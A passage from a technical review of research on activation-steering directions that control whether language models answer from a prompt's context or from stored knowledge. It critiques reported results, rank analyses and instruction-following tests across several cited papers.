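The conversation tasks also don't measure a choice between context and stored knowledge. In one LoCoMo example, the model has to say where a speaker called Jolene went diving. It describes a dive spot vaguely without steering and answers "Phuket" with steering. The model has no stored knowledge about Jolene, so steering cannot have worked by overriding a stored answer. It may have made the model search the conversation more carefully or give more specific answers. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that, outside RGB, a correct answer does not show what caused the original error.

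Other methods sometimes do as well as the direction or better. On LongMemEval, CK-PLUG, which adjusts token probabilities, scored 46.8 in Llama and 44.1 in Qwen, compared with 45.4 and 43.8 for the direction, but the results table marks the direction's scores in bold as the best.

### A reversed sign

Lou and colleagues define the steering coefficient α so that positive values favour stored knowledge, but the examples in their appendix do not fit this definition. The appendix presents 23 retrieval and conversation questions on which steering made the model use the prompt better, and α is between 0.5 and 2 in all of them.

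One of the RGB questions asks who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2013, and its passages name Dominic Thiem. The unsteered model correctly answers "Andy Murray". With steering at α = 1.5, the model answers "Dominic Thiem", although according to the definition this edit should have pushed it further toward Murray.

The most likely explanation is that the code for these tasks subtracts the averages in the opposite order. The RGB prompts have almost the same form as the NQ-Swap prompts (passages, then a question and the word "Answer"), and on NQ-Swap positive coefficients clearly produce stored answers, so it would be strange if the same edit had the opposite effect on RGB. If only the order changed, the transfer results still hold and the appendix needs a correction.

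If the sign is right, however, the results undermine the paper's main claim. An edit that makes a model ignore a passage on NQ-Swap would make it rely on passages in RGB and CRAG. Movement along the same line in activation space might still affect the model's behavior on all three, but Lou and colleagues could not describe v as a shared preference for information in the prompt.

The sign might also differ from task to task, for instance if both signs were tried on each task and the better one was kept. The results table does not list the coefficients, so we cannot rule this out from the table. Testing both signs on every task would settle this. With one shared direction, the same sign should raise the score on every task, and the opposite sign should generally lower it. Until the discrepancy is explained, the small gains on CRAG and the conversation tasks are weak evidence for a shared direction.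 The RGB gains are large enough to show that the edit has a real effect, but they do not establish its sign either.

### Costs and failures

On questions without a conflicting passage, steering toward either source lowers accuracy from the unsteered 100%.

| Data | Steered toward stored knowledge | Steered toward the context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | 80.8% | 86.7% |
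| CounterFact | 88.8% | 91.7% |

On MacNoise, steering toward stored knowledge raises Llama's rate of stored answers by 13.8 points when a passage is false, but loses 19.2 points when there is no conflict. Leaving the edit on all the time would help overall only if more than about 58% of prompts contained a false passage, since the gains and losses balance when 13.8p = 19.2(1 − p), where p is the share of such prompts. Augenstein notes that real search results rarely contain conflicts, so a permanent edit of this kind would usually do more harm than good.

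Applying the edit only when it is needed could reduce its side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares methods for steering safety-related behaviours in Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. It reports that conditional steering, which changes activations only on some inputs, is often about as effective as constant steering and has fewer side effects. For knowledge conflicts, this would require reliably detecting false passages, which is harder than steering.

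Large coefficients can also make a model's output unusable. Lou and colleagues varied the coefficient α and reported the number of valid outputs at each setting, though they do not explain what makes an output invalid. On MacNoise, the unsteered model produced 1,047 valid outputs, compared with 689 at α = 1.8 and 159 at α = 2.0.

This also affects the success rates, because the table appears to calculate each rate from the valid outputs alone. Suppose a model answers 36 of 100 questions from stored knowledge. If steering leaves those 36 answers unchanged but makes 28 of the others invalid, the rate rises from 36% to 36/72 = 50%, although the model has not switched any answers to stored knowledge.

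Multiplying each rate by the number of valid outputs gives the approximate number of answers from the desired source, shown below for Llama.

| Desired source and data | Unsteered | Steered | Answers from that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, ParaConflict | 15.9% of 1,711 | 85.6% of 1,687 | 272 → 1,444 |
| Stored, MacNoise | 46.7% of 1,047 | 72.4% of 749 | 489 → 542 |
| Stored, CounterFact | 36.1% of 2,160 | 48.1% of 1,565 | 780 → 753 |
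| Context, ParaConflict | 81.8% of 1,711 | 98.8% of 1,292 | 1,400 → 1,276 |
| Context, MacNoise | 27.3% of 1,047 | 43.8% of 706 | 286 → 309 |
| Context, CounterFact | 60.8% of 2,160 | 63.0% of 2,005 | 1,313 → 1,263 |

All six rates rise, but in three cases the number of answers from the desired source falls. On MemoTrap, stored answers fall from about 418 to 398 while the rate rises from 67.0% to 85.6%. The large effect toward stored knowledge on ParaConflict is real, since almost all of those outputs remained valid. On CounterFact, transfer to Llama remains weak even with the higher coefficient of 3.0, which raises the rate by 12 points but slightly reduces the number of stored answers.

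The steered rates in this table are higher than those in the main transfer results, so the two sets probably used different coefficients. Lou and colleagues write that they did not choose coefficients again for each new dataset, but the selected values range from 1.6 to 3.0 toward stored knowledge and from −1.0 to −2.0 toward the context. In all eight cases, including MemoTrap, the selected value gives the highest rate of those listed, so they appear to have tuned these coefficients on the test datasets. The main transfer results may not have the same problem, but the paper does not give the counts needed to check.

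Steering does not change some answers. When asked which country borders both Belarus and Romania, with a passage that names Kentucky, the model continues to answer "Ukraine" at every coefficient up to −1. In other cases, steering produces an answer that matches neither the passage nor the unsteered model's answer. When asked where the characters of *Gossip Girl* go to college, with a passage that gives "St Pancras International", a London railway station, the unsteered model answers "Yale" and the steered model names the characters' school. The answer can also combine the passage with stored knowledge, as when the model places the sinking of the *Titanic* "at the Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean".

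Many of these substitutes are absurd, such as Kentucky as a country or a railway station as the place where someone went to college. This may make steering toward the context look less effective than it would be with plausible errors.

### How reliably other steering directions transfer

Steering vectors often transfer unevenly. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means vectors in Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personality traits and opinions. For each question, they added the vector at several strengths and recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer that expressed the trait. A question's steerability is the slope of this preference against the vector's strength, and a negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

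In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope. Some of the variation came from irrelevant features, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they computed the vectors.

An average can hide such reversals. Llama's rate of stored answers on CounterFact rose from 35.7% to 38.9%. Lou and colleagues report only the totals, so steering may have switched about 3% of the answers to stored knowledge and none away from it, or 25% to it and 22% away from it.

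To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts usually stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Steerability was also similar across the two models, which suggests that it depends more on the dataset than on the model. The knowledge-selection direction only partly follows this pattern. Its gain toward stored knowledge is largest on ParaConflict in all four models, but its gain on CounterFact is 29 points in Gemma and 3 in Llama.

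Tan and colleagues also found a weak tendency for vectors to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaves similarly. In Llama, however, the direction transfers much better to ParaConflict than to CounterFact, even though the unsteered model's behavior on CounterFact is closer to its behavior on NQ-Swap. Without steering, Llama gives stored answers to 33.7% of the questions on NQ-Swap, 35.7% on CounterFact and 15.8% on ParaConflict.

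*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steers models to acknowledge a cue from the prompt in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the size of the effect depended mainly on the cue and dataset used for testing, and much less on those used to compute the vector. Some vectors had no effect on the data used to compute them but worked on other data, so weak steering on one dataset doesn't prove that a direction is wrong.

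Other vectors transfer poorly or not at all. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made no obvious difference on 540 new questions covering nine behaviours. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then applied the vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, although the tweet style became stronger in both models. They scored the two settings with different judge models and scales, which may account for some of the change.

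Two related papers try to predict from the activations whether steering will work. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) concludes from tests of Llama-2 7B on 36 datasets that steering works where a single linear direction represents the behaviour well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two measurable signs of this: how closely the difference within each pair of prompts agrees with the average difference, and how well the two sets of activations separate. Lou and colleagues could calculate both for each of their datasets. If the differences between clean and conflict prompts point in more varied directions on CounterFact than on ParaConflict, this would help to explain why steering Llama works so much better on ParaConflict.

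*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Lou and colleagues' paper, makes the broadest comparison. It tests 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making Gemma-2 2B and 9B express up to 500 particular concepts. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, steering often still produced the concept, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant to the request, which a test that counts only the desired answer would not detect.

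Yang and colleagues also found that no method of editing activations expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt without causing greater side effects. Lou and colleagues compare their direction with other technical methods, but not with a plain instruction to ignore the passage or rely on it. Minder and colleagues make this comparison, and the instruction scored higher in their fine-tuned Llama model. A developer who can edit the prompt should therefore try an instruction first.

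Results from a few models may not hold for others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods, originally tried on only a handful of models, on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the additional models showed no improvement or became worse. Lou and colleagues tested four larger models, and in most of them increasing α still moved answers from the context toward stored knowledge. But those tests covered only NQ-Swap and MacNoise, so all the evidence for transfer to CounterFact, RGB and the conversation tasks comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

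## Geometric evidence on how many dimensions are needed

Minder and colleagues set the rank of their subspace to one in advance because the choice between context and stored knowledge is binary. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) argue that one dimension is too few to measure how much each source contributes to an answer.

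### One reading for two amounts

Suppose stored knowledge contributes an amount p to an answer and the context contributes an amount c. A direction that measures the difference p − c gives 0.8 when p is 0.9 and c is 0.1. It gives 0 both when the two amounts are 0.9 and when they are 0.1, so it can't distinguish strong support from both sources from almost no support from either.

Islam and colleagues state this as a theorem. They write an activation as

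h = c·u_c + p·u_p + ξ,

where u_c and u_p are perpendicular unit vectors for the context and stored knowledge, and ξ is everything at right angles to both. A single direction v then gives the reading

v·h = ac + bp,

with a = v·u_c and b = v·u_p. If neither a nor b is zero, raising c by δ and lowering p by aδ/b leaves the reading unchanged, so many pairs of amounts fit the same number. If v points exactly along u_c, the reading gives c but contains no information about p.

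The theorem is correct, but it would hold for any two quantities, since one equation cannot determine two unknowns. It also assumes that the model has a separate direction for each source, which only experiments can show.

The argument matters most outside pure conflicts, which are the only cases that Minder and colleagues studied. Islam and colleagues distinguish four:

| Case | Answers from the two sources | Final answer |
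|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The same | The shared answer |
| Complementary | Different, but useful together | Combines both |
| Conflicting | Different | One of the two |
| Irrelevant | The context has no bearing on the stored answer | The stored answer |

Suppression, in which the context keeps a model from using what it knows, occurs in the conflicting cases. In other cases, a model may need both the context and its stored knowledge. One test question asks which action can help a person save money. The context says that the Daily Grind Cafe is a popular place to eat lunch out and that guests at a potluck party bring their own lunch. It never mentions prices, so the model has to add that eating out costs more.

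### Learning the two axes

Islam and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B on four datasets. Two of these, BaseFakepedia and the multi-hop questions, were used in the earlier experiments. The others were StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, and OpenBookQA, which tests common sense.

The researchers gave the model each question with three instructions: ignore the context, consider only the context, or consider the context. The last instruction leaves the model free to use both the context and its stored knowledge. By patching activations between this prompt and each of the other two, they found the layers that mattered for each source. In Llama, these were layers 13 to 18 for stored knowledge and 15 to 17 for the context.

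In the layers common to both ranges, Islam and colleagues learned a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors. They took the vector with larger values on answers given under "ignore the context" as the stored-knowledge axis, and the one with larger values under "only consider the context" as the context axis. An activation's values along these axes are its scores p and c. They learned the plane on OpenBookQA and used it unchanged on the other datasets.

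However, many pairs of axes span the same plane. If u_c = (1, 0) and u_p = (0, 1), an activation (0.9, 0.1) has a context score of 0.9 and a stored-knowledge score of 0.1. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees changes the scores to 0.71 and −0.57 but leaves the plane unchanged, so patching the plane has the same effect on the answer. Successful patching can therefore identify the plane without showing which axis in it measures which source. The labelling rule does not resolve this, because it only names whichever two vectors training returned.

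Learning the plane on StrategyQA instead gave similar axes, with cosine similarities above 0.9, so the result is at least stable. The method forces the two axes to be perpendicular, so their average cosine had to be 0.00 and is not evidence that they are well separated, though Islam and colleagues cite it as such.

A test with different amounts of context supports the two scores better:

| Context in the prompt | Stored score p | Context score c | p − c | p + c |
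|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| First 50 tokens | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.02 | 1.72 |

The difference p − c is almost the same with part of the context as with all of it, but the sum p + c is 0.49 higher with all of it. This is the situation the theorem describes. However, Islam and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages, and the stored-knowledge score oddly falls and then rises as the context grows.

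In their main analysis, they give up this advantage. To follow the two sources through a written explanation, they divide each score by the sum of the two, so the shares always add up to 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 become 0.5 and 0.5, and so do scores of 0.1 and 0.1. The resulting curves contain one independent number per token, and show Llama relying more on the context at the start of most explanations and slightly more on stored knowledge later. They keep the original scores only for single-token answers.

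### The tests of rank 1 and rank 2

Islam and colleagues used two tests to show that one dimension is not enough. In one, they measured where answers from each of the four cases fell along a rank-1 direction. The cases had overlapping ranges of values, with averages close to zero. The researchers reasoned that an adequate direction would give each case its own range, with an average far from zero.

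A good switch could fail this test. If half the answers in a set come from the context, with a value of 6, and half come from stored knowledge, with a value of −6, the average is 0. In supportive cases, both sources give the same answer, so the switch has no correct position. The neutral point also may not be zero, as the settings for Gemma showed.

The test may also measure the signal at the wrong token. Minder and colleagues learned their direction at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses its answer. Islam and colleagues measured the value on the answer token, after the model has chosen, and a direction that controls the choice at one position does not necessarily still indicate it at the next. Islam and colleagues refer to Minder and colleagues' method for training their rank-1 direction, but do not state which dataset or token position they used.

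The other test asks how many dimensions account for the variation among answer activations. It stacks the activations into a matrix H and calculates

EV_r = (σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²),

where the σs are the singular values of HHᵀ in descending order, each giving the strength of one direction. This share reached 1.0 at rank 2 in all three models, and Islam and colleagues conclude that two dimensions are sufficient.

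The formula overstates the share of the strongest directions because it squares the singular values of HHᵀ, which are already the squares of those of H. For example, if the squared singular values of H are 10, 5 and five values of 1, the top two directions account for 15/20, or 75%, but the formula gives (100 + 25)/130, or 96%.

As written, the calculation also does not subtract the average activation first, so the strongest direction may be little more than the average that all answers share. At rank 2, that would leave only one direction of actual variation. More fundamentally, the directions in which activations vary most need not be those that select a source. For this reason, Islam and colleagues reject principal component analysis, a standard method of finding directions of high variance, as a baseline for their method.

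### Setting both values by hand

An intervention provides more direct evidence for the plane. Islam and colleagues removed the instruction, set both scores to constants, and counted how often the model gave the same answer as it had with the instruction. They set p to 2.5 and c to 1.95 for stored knowledge, p to 2.0 and c to 2.5 for the context, and both scores to 2.5 for both sources. The table shows the agreement in Llama.

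| Data | Toward stored knowledge | Toward the context | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseFakepedia | 86.5% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Multi-hop | 87.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| StrategyQA | 91.0% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

In Gemma and Mistral, agreement ranged from 82.7% to 92.5%. Agreement is an easier test than the pair accuracy on which the single direction scored 83%. If Llama repeats the context's false answer even when told to ignore the context, an edit that leaves that answer unchanged counts as a success. On supportive questions, all three instructions may produce the same answer, so even an edit with no effect would score well. Islam and colleagues do not report agreement without steering or with a rank-1 edit.

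A single dimension could also distinguish the three settings, because their values of p − c (0.55, −0.5 and 0) all differ. A test of the theorem would compare settings with the same p − c, such as p = c = 2.5 and p = c = 0.5, and check whether the model behaves differently.

### Controlling a choice and measuring its causes

Even if measuring two contributions requires two dimensions, choosing between them may require only one. Suppose that later layers follow the context whenever its contribution, c, is greater than that of stored knowledge, p. If c and p both start at 0.9, an edit that adds 0.1 to c and subtracts 0.1 from p gives c = 1.0 and p = 0.8. If both start at 0.1, the same edit gives c = 0.2 and p = 0. The model then follows the context in both cases. The edit moves activations along one direction, and it works in both cases even though they started with the same value along that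 direction.

The theorem therefore does not contradict Minder and colleagues, who claimed control over a binary choice. But it limits what we can infer from a value measured along their direction. A value near the middle might mean that the sources agree, that neither provides much useful information, or that the model has not settled on one.

Some behaviours could need a second dimension even for control. When Islam and colleagues prompt for written explanations, they instruct the model to answer "Unknown" if it cannot answer the question. That answer would be right when p and c are both 0.1 and wrong when both are 0.9, so a control that changes only their difference could not be used to request it. Answers that combine the two sources might pose a similar problem, and Minder and colleagues call for datasets in which a model has to integrate both.

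For the binary choice, no one seems to have compared the context-sensitivity direction with a rank-2 subspace learned by the same method. If the rank-2 subspace raised pair accuracy from 83% most of the way to the 95% achieved with instructions, one dimension would be capturing only part of the mechanism.

### Rank tests on pictures and beliefs

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) made a comparison of this kind for a related task in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They gave models short prompts, such as one that describes a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, then ends with "Consider the cup." Other prompts replaced the painting with a belief, a dream, a past event or a hypothetical situation. They used the same training method as Minder and colleagues to learn subspaces that control which colour the model names, and varied the rank of these subspaces.

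| Subspace exchanged in Qwen2.5-3B | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference in means | 58.3% |
| Learned, rank 1 | 88.3% |
| Learned, rank 2 | 96.7% |
| Learned, rank 4 | 100% |

The random direction does so well because the exchange itself lets some of the other colour through. The rank-1 subspace closes 72% of the gap between the random direction and full control.

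These figures come from a single training run. Over three runs, rank 1 averaged 96%. It reached 100% in Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, with one run for each model. In an online summary of the paper, Steele and colleagues write that full control requires a subspace, not just a direction, but two of their three models do not fit that description.

Subspaces trained on one kind of framing worked better on other framings at rank 4 than at rank 2 in Qwen and Pythia, but not in Falcon3. The researchers scored this transfer from 0, for a random subspace of the same size, to 1, for control as good as on the original framing. At rank 4, the score was 0.79 in Qwen, 0.82 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. Increasing the rank to 8 changed these scores by at most 0.06.

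So the rank that suffices for one kind of prompt may be too low for a wider range. If the same is true of knowledge conflicts, a subspace with a few dimensions might transfer better than the single directions that Minder and colleagues and Lou and colleagues tested.

The number of dimensions also depends on which output the experimenter measures. In another test, Steele and colleagues added a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben, so the model had to infer the recipient from the colour. A subspace trained to switch the colour that Qwen stated did so every time but never changed the recipient. A different subspace switched the recipient every time and the stated colour in 32% of cases.

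These results come from one group, in models of about 3 billion parameters, and the task does not involve stored knowledge. The prompt states both colours, so the model only has to choose between two parts of its context. A difference in means did no better than chance here, whereas Lou and colleagues' averaged direction had clear effects on knowledge conflicts. The two tasks may therefore use different mechanisms.

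### A subspace with little direct effect on the output

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for context use in a much larger subspace. The matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores responds strongly to some directions and very weakly to others. For example, if a score were 10x + 0.01y, changing y by 1 would change the score by only 0.01, but later layers could still use y.

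Kuleshova and colleagues took the 5% of directions to which this matrix responds least, which is 205 of 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 8B. A signal that selects between context and stored knowledge could plausibly lie there, because it has to influence later layers without favouring any particular word.

To test this, they shuffled the parts of the activations in this subspace among the token positions of a prompt, in layers 20 to 23. As a control, they shuffled a different subspace, chosen so that shuffling it harmed the model's general ability to predict text by the same amount. The control subspace needed far more dimensions, 2,648 in Qwen and 1,046 in Llama. The table shows how often the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. For NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, the desired answer is the one in the passage. The other datasets contain yes-or-no questions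 with no passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan.

| Data | Qwen: no edit | 205 dimensions | Control | Llama: no edit | 205 dimensions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 88% | 22% | 81% | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| ConflictQA | 98% | 54% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Cities | 100% | 99% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sports | 95% | 93% | 81% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Celebrities | 96% | 95% | 80% | 96% | 95% | 96% |

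In Qwen, the shuffle severely damages the use of context but leaves the recall of facts almost intact. The effect in Llama is similar but much smaller. This is close to the removal test missing for the context-sensitivity direction, because it shows that the model's use of a passage depends on something in the subspace.

When the researchers shuffled the subspace on NQ-Swap, the stored answer and an unrelated wrong answer became more likely by almost the same amount. The model seems to lose access to the passage without turning to its stored knowledge in particular. In sequences of random tokens that repeat, exchanging this subspace between sequences reduced Qwen's accuracy at copying the second half almost to zero. The subspace may therefore support copying in general rather than a choice between sources.

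The number 205 comes from the 5% cutoff and is not an estimate of how many dimensions the model uses. In Qwen, the NQ-Swap rate fell to 76% with a 32-dimensional subspace, 63% with 64 dimensions, 37% with 128 and 22% with 205. The effect was not complete at any of these sizes.

### Conflict as a change of angle

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, describe how a false claim changes an activation but do not count dimensions. Lou and colleagues cite this account as their reason for choosing a layer by the angle between clean and conflict prompts.

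Before the model converts an activation into token scores, it rescales the vector to a standard length. The score of a token with output vector w is therefore

L = (x·w)/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the activation x. If x = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0), the score is 1. Halving x to (0.5, 0) leaves the score at 1. Adding (0, 1) to the original x turns it by 45 degrees and lowers the score to 0.71, although the part of x along w is the same as before.

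Zhang and Lin took 300 multiple-choice questions and added several kinds of false claim to each, for 1,500 trials. They kept only the trials in which Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1 8B or GLM-4-9B first answered correctly and then adopted the false answer. They then calculated the change in the last token's activation and compared it with the output vector of the correct answer.

| Model | Length before ÷ length after | Cosine of the change with the correct answer |
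|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.01 | −0.115 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −0.146 |

The activations became about 2% longer in Llama and slightly shorter in the other two models, so a change in length cannot explain the lost answers. The measured cosines are close to 0, whereas a cosine of −1 would mean that the false claim pushes directly against the correct answer. Zhang and Lin conclude that the claim turns the activation sideways, past the correct answer.

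In thousands of dimensions, though, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near 0 is weak evidence for a specific mechanism. In 4,096 dimensions, chance values are typically about 0.016 in size. Llama's −0.060 is nearly four times that, so there is some direct opposition to the correct answer. The cosine also closely predicts how much the correct answer's score drops, with R² values of 0.90 in Qwen and 0.87 in GLM (1 would be a perfect fit), but this is largely built into the calculation because the score is a product of the activation and the same output vector.

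Zhang and Lin did not edit any activations. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) does, in a test of a different kind of conflict, where small added weight matrices contain a fact that contradicts the base model. It splits the resulting change in an activation into parts parallel and perpendicular to the original vector, then adds each part separately to the original. The study concludes that the added weights move the activation in a new direction rather than strengthening what was already there.

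A change in the angle of activations is compatible with steering of any rank. Each activation turns in the plane that contains its old and new vectors, and this plane differs from prompt to prompt. Even rank-1 steering, which adds one fixed direction to many activations, would turn each of them in its own plane.

### Why the ranks are not comparable

The reported numbers answer different questions:

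| Study | Rank | How the researchers arrived at it | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | 1 | Fixed in advance | Whether setting a value selects the source |
| Islam and colleagues | 2 | Variation among answer activations | Whether two scores describe both sources |
| Steele and colleagues | 1 to 4 | Smallest rank with full control | Whether an exchange selects one of two stated colours |
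| Kuleshova and colleagues | 205 | A cutoff of 5% | Whether shuffling damages context use |
| Zhang and Lin | None | – | How an activation changes in a conflict |

The studies also use different models, layers and token positions. For example, Steele and colleagues worked at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, while Minder and colleagues worked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama.

A successful edit gives an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed to produce an effect. If editing one direction can switch the answer, one dimension is enough, even if the model normally uses several. The damage from shuffling 205 dimensions shows that they contain something the model needs, but a single important direction among them would be enough to cause it.

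The gradual decline that Kuleshova and colleagues observed could still come from a single direction. If that direction were spread evenly over all 205 dimensions, a subspace of 32 dimensions would contain about 16% of its squared length, and a subspace of 128 would contain about 62%. Shuffling more dimensions would therefore disturb more of that direction.

One could check the context-sensitivity direction by measuring how much of its squared length lies in the 205-dimensional subspace. A random direction would have about 5% there. If the learned direction had much more, the experiments with ranks 1 and 205 might be detecting parts of the same mechanism.

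## Evidence on instruction-following

A prompt can contain a statement to believe, a source to use, or a command to obey. "The capital of France is London" is a statement that a model can accept or reject. "Only consider the context in answering the query" specifies the source to use. "Answer in capital letters" is a command that applies wherever the facts come from.

The instruction "Ignore the context" requires a model to follow one part of its prompt and disregard another. A direction that made models follow everything in the prompt would therefore have no clear effect here, but a direction for choosing between sources would have one.

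### What the context-sensitivity direction could encode

Minder and colleagues learned the context-sensitivity direction from pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction about which source to use. The direction could encode the instruction, the resulting choice of source, or both. It is less likely to encode a general tendency to follow instructions, because the training pairs include only items on which the model followed both instructions. That tendency should hardly differ between the two prompts, and exchanging a value that is the same on both would change nothing.

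The edit with fixed values works even when the prompt contains no command like "Ignore the context", so the later layers don't need the words of the command. But the edit may put the model in the same state as reading that command would, so the test does not distinguish a command from a choice.

A better test would use prompts where the model rejects a passage without being told to, for instance because the claim is absurd. If the value along the direction still moved toward stored knowledge, the direction would encode the choice of source, however the model made that choice. If the value moved only when the prompt contained a command, the direction would probably encode the command.

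It would also help to test whether the edit makes the model more or less likely to follow an unrelated instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters. Minder and colleagues left the direction's influence on instruction-following to future work, and no one seems to have published such a test since.

### A command against a familiar phrase

Lou and colleagues tested their knowledge-selection direction on instructions. A typical MemoTrap prompt is "Write a quote that ends in the word 'heavy': Absence makes the heart grow". The familiar ending is "fonder", so the model must either follow the instruction or complete the phrase from memory. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each kind of ending before and after steering toward it with the direction from NQ-Swap.

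| Model | Familiar ending | Requested ending |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.7 → 75.4 | 30.0 → 53.3 |
| Qwen | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.3 → 13.4 |
| Gemma | 76.1 → 78.8 | 16.2 → 20.2 |
| Mistral | 70.3 → 83.5 | 27.5 → 48.4 |

The gains of more than 20 points toward the requested ending in Llama and Mistral are too large to be noise. Based on Lou and colleagues' counts of valid outputs for Llama, the number with the requested ending rises from about 188 to 331 at the setting they list as selected, so the higher rate does not come from discarding invalid outputs.

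However, how well a model responds to steering depends on the dataset. Steering toward the context raises Gemma's rate by 25 points on the short false statements of CounterFact but by only 4 points on MemoTrap. It raises Llama's rate by less than 1 point on CounterFact but by 23 points on MemoTrap. If the direction controlled a single preference for anything in the prompt, a model that responds strongly on one dataset would probably respond strongly on the other. A coefficient that suits one dataset and not the other could also produce these differences.

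A model can also succeed on MemoTrap by copying from the prompt without following the instruction. The word "heavy" is in the prompt, so an edit that encourages copying would make it more likely. The scoring rule seems to count a copied word as a success, because it looks for the word anywhere in the first 256 tokens and does not check that the quote ends with it. In Lou and colleagues' comparison of three directions, the one computed from irrelevant passages achieved about two-thirds of the main direction's gain toward the requested ending. Those passages contain no relevant command, which makes it more plausible that the edit affects the use of prompt text in general.

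Instructions to avoid a word would be more informative, because copying and obeying would then produce different words. If the prompt asked for a quote that does not end in "fonder", a model that was only copying would still end the quote with "fonder".

### IFEval and FollowBench

Lou and colleagues also applied the direction to 500 prompts from each of two general tests of instruction-following, IFEval and FollowBench. IFEval prompts require properties that a program can check, such as a set number of sections or valid JSON (a structured data format), and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. FollowBench covers six categories of constraint, and its score is the average over them. The random control is a direction computed from a random split of the prompts.

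| Test and model | No steering | Random control | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Llama | 33.6 ± 1.0 | 33.9 ± 1.1 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| IFEval, Qwen | 34.9 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.0 | 36.2 ± 1.3 |
| IFEval, Gemma | 29.2 ± 0.9 | 29.8 ± 1.2 | 30.5 ± 0.9 |
| IFEval, Mistral | 25.1 ± 0.8 | 25.1 ± 0.9 | 29.4 ± 1.1 |
| FollowBench, Llama | 14.5 ± 0.6 | 12.9 ± 0.5 | 14.9 ± 0.7 |
| FollowBench, Qwen | 15.7 ± 0.5 | 15.7 ± 1.3 | 18.3 ± 0.9 |
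| FollowBench, Gemma | 16.1 ± 0.1 | 15.7 ± 0.7 | 17.0 ± 0.8 |
| FollowBench, Mistral | 14.9 ± 0.4 | 14.9 ± 0.6 | 15.9 ± 0.8 |

Llama gains 1.4 points on IFEval, or seven prompts out of 500. If the two reported spreads are independent, the spread of the difference is √(1.0² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.6 points, which is larger than the gain. An appendix lists the gain as 3.0, but the scores do not support that figure. On FollowBench, Llama gains 0.4 points with the knowledge-selection direction, while the random control direction lowers the score by 1.6 points, a change four times as large. The Llama results provide essentially no evidence that the knowledge-selection direction affects instruction-following.

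The best evidence is Mistral's gain of 4.3 points on IFEval, about three times the combined spread, and Qwen's gain of 2.6 points on FollowBench, about two and a half times the combined spread. The other four gains are close to the spread or below it. All eight gains are positive, which would be unusual if the direction had no effect, but the models answered the same prompts, and Lou and colleagues may have chosen the coefficients after seeing the scores. They also do not explain what the ± figures measure. Their default decoding is deterministic, so repeated runs of an unsteered model should give the same answers.

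Truncated answers may also have contributed to the low scores. Lou and colleagues' default settings stop each output after 200 tokens. If this limit applied to IFEval, a long answer would be cut off before it reached a required closing phrase or minimum length. An edit could then raise the score merely by making answers shorter. Comparing the average length of steered and unsteered answers would be a simple check.

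In the published examples, steering changed the format of the answers. When asked for a clown's résumé in four sections, an unsteered model used ordinary headings, while the steered one labelled the sections Section 1 to Section 4 as required. But Lou and colleagues picked these examples from cases that steering had corrected, so the examples do not show how often steering made a correct answer wrong. The coefficients in these examples are all positive, which is the same sign discrepancy as in the retrieval and memory examples.

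### Directions computed from instruction-following itself

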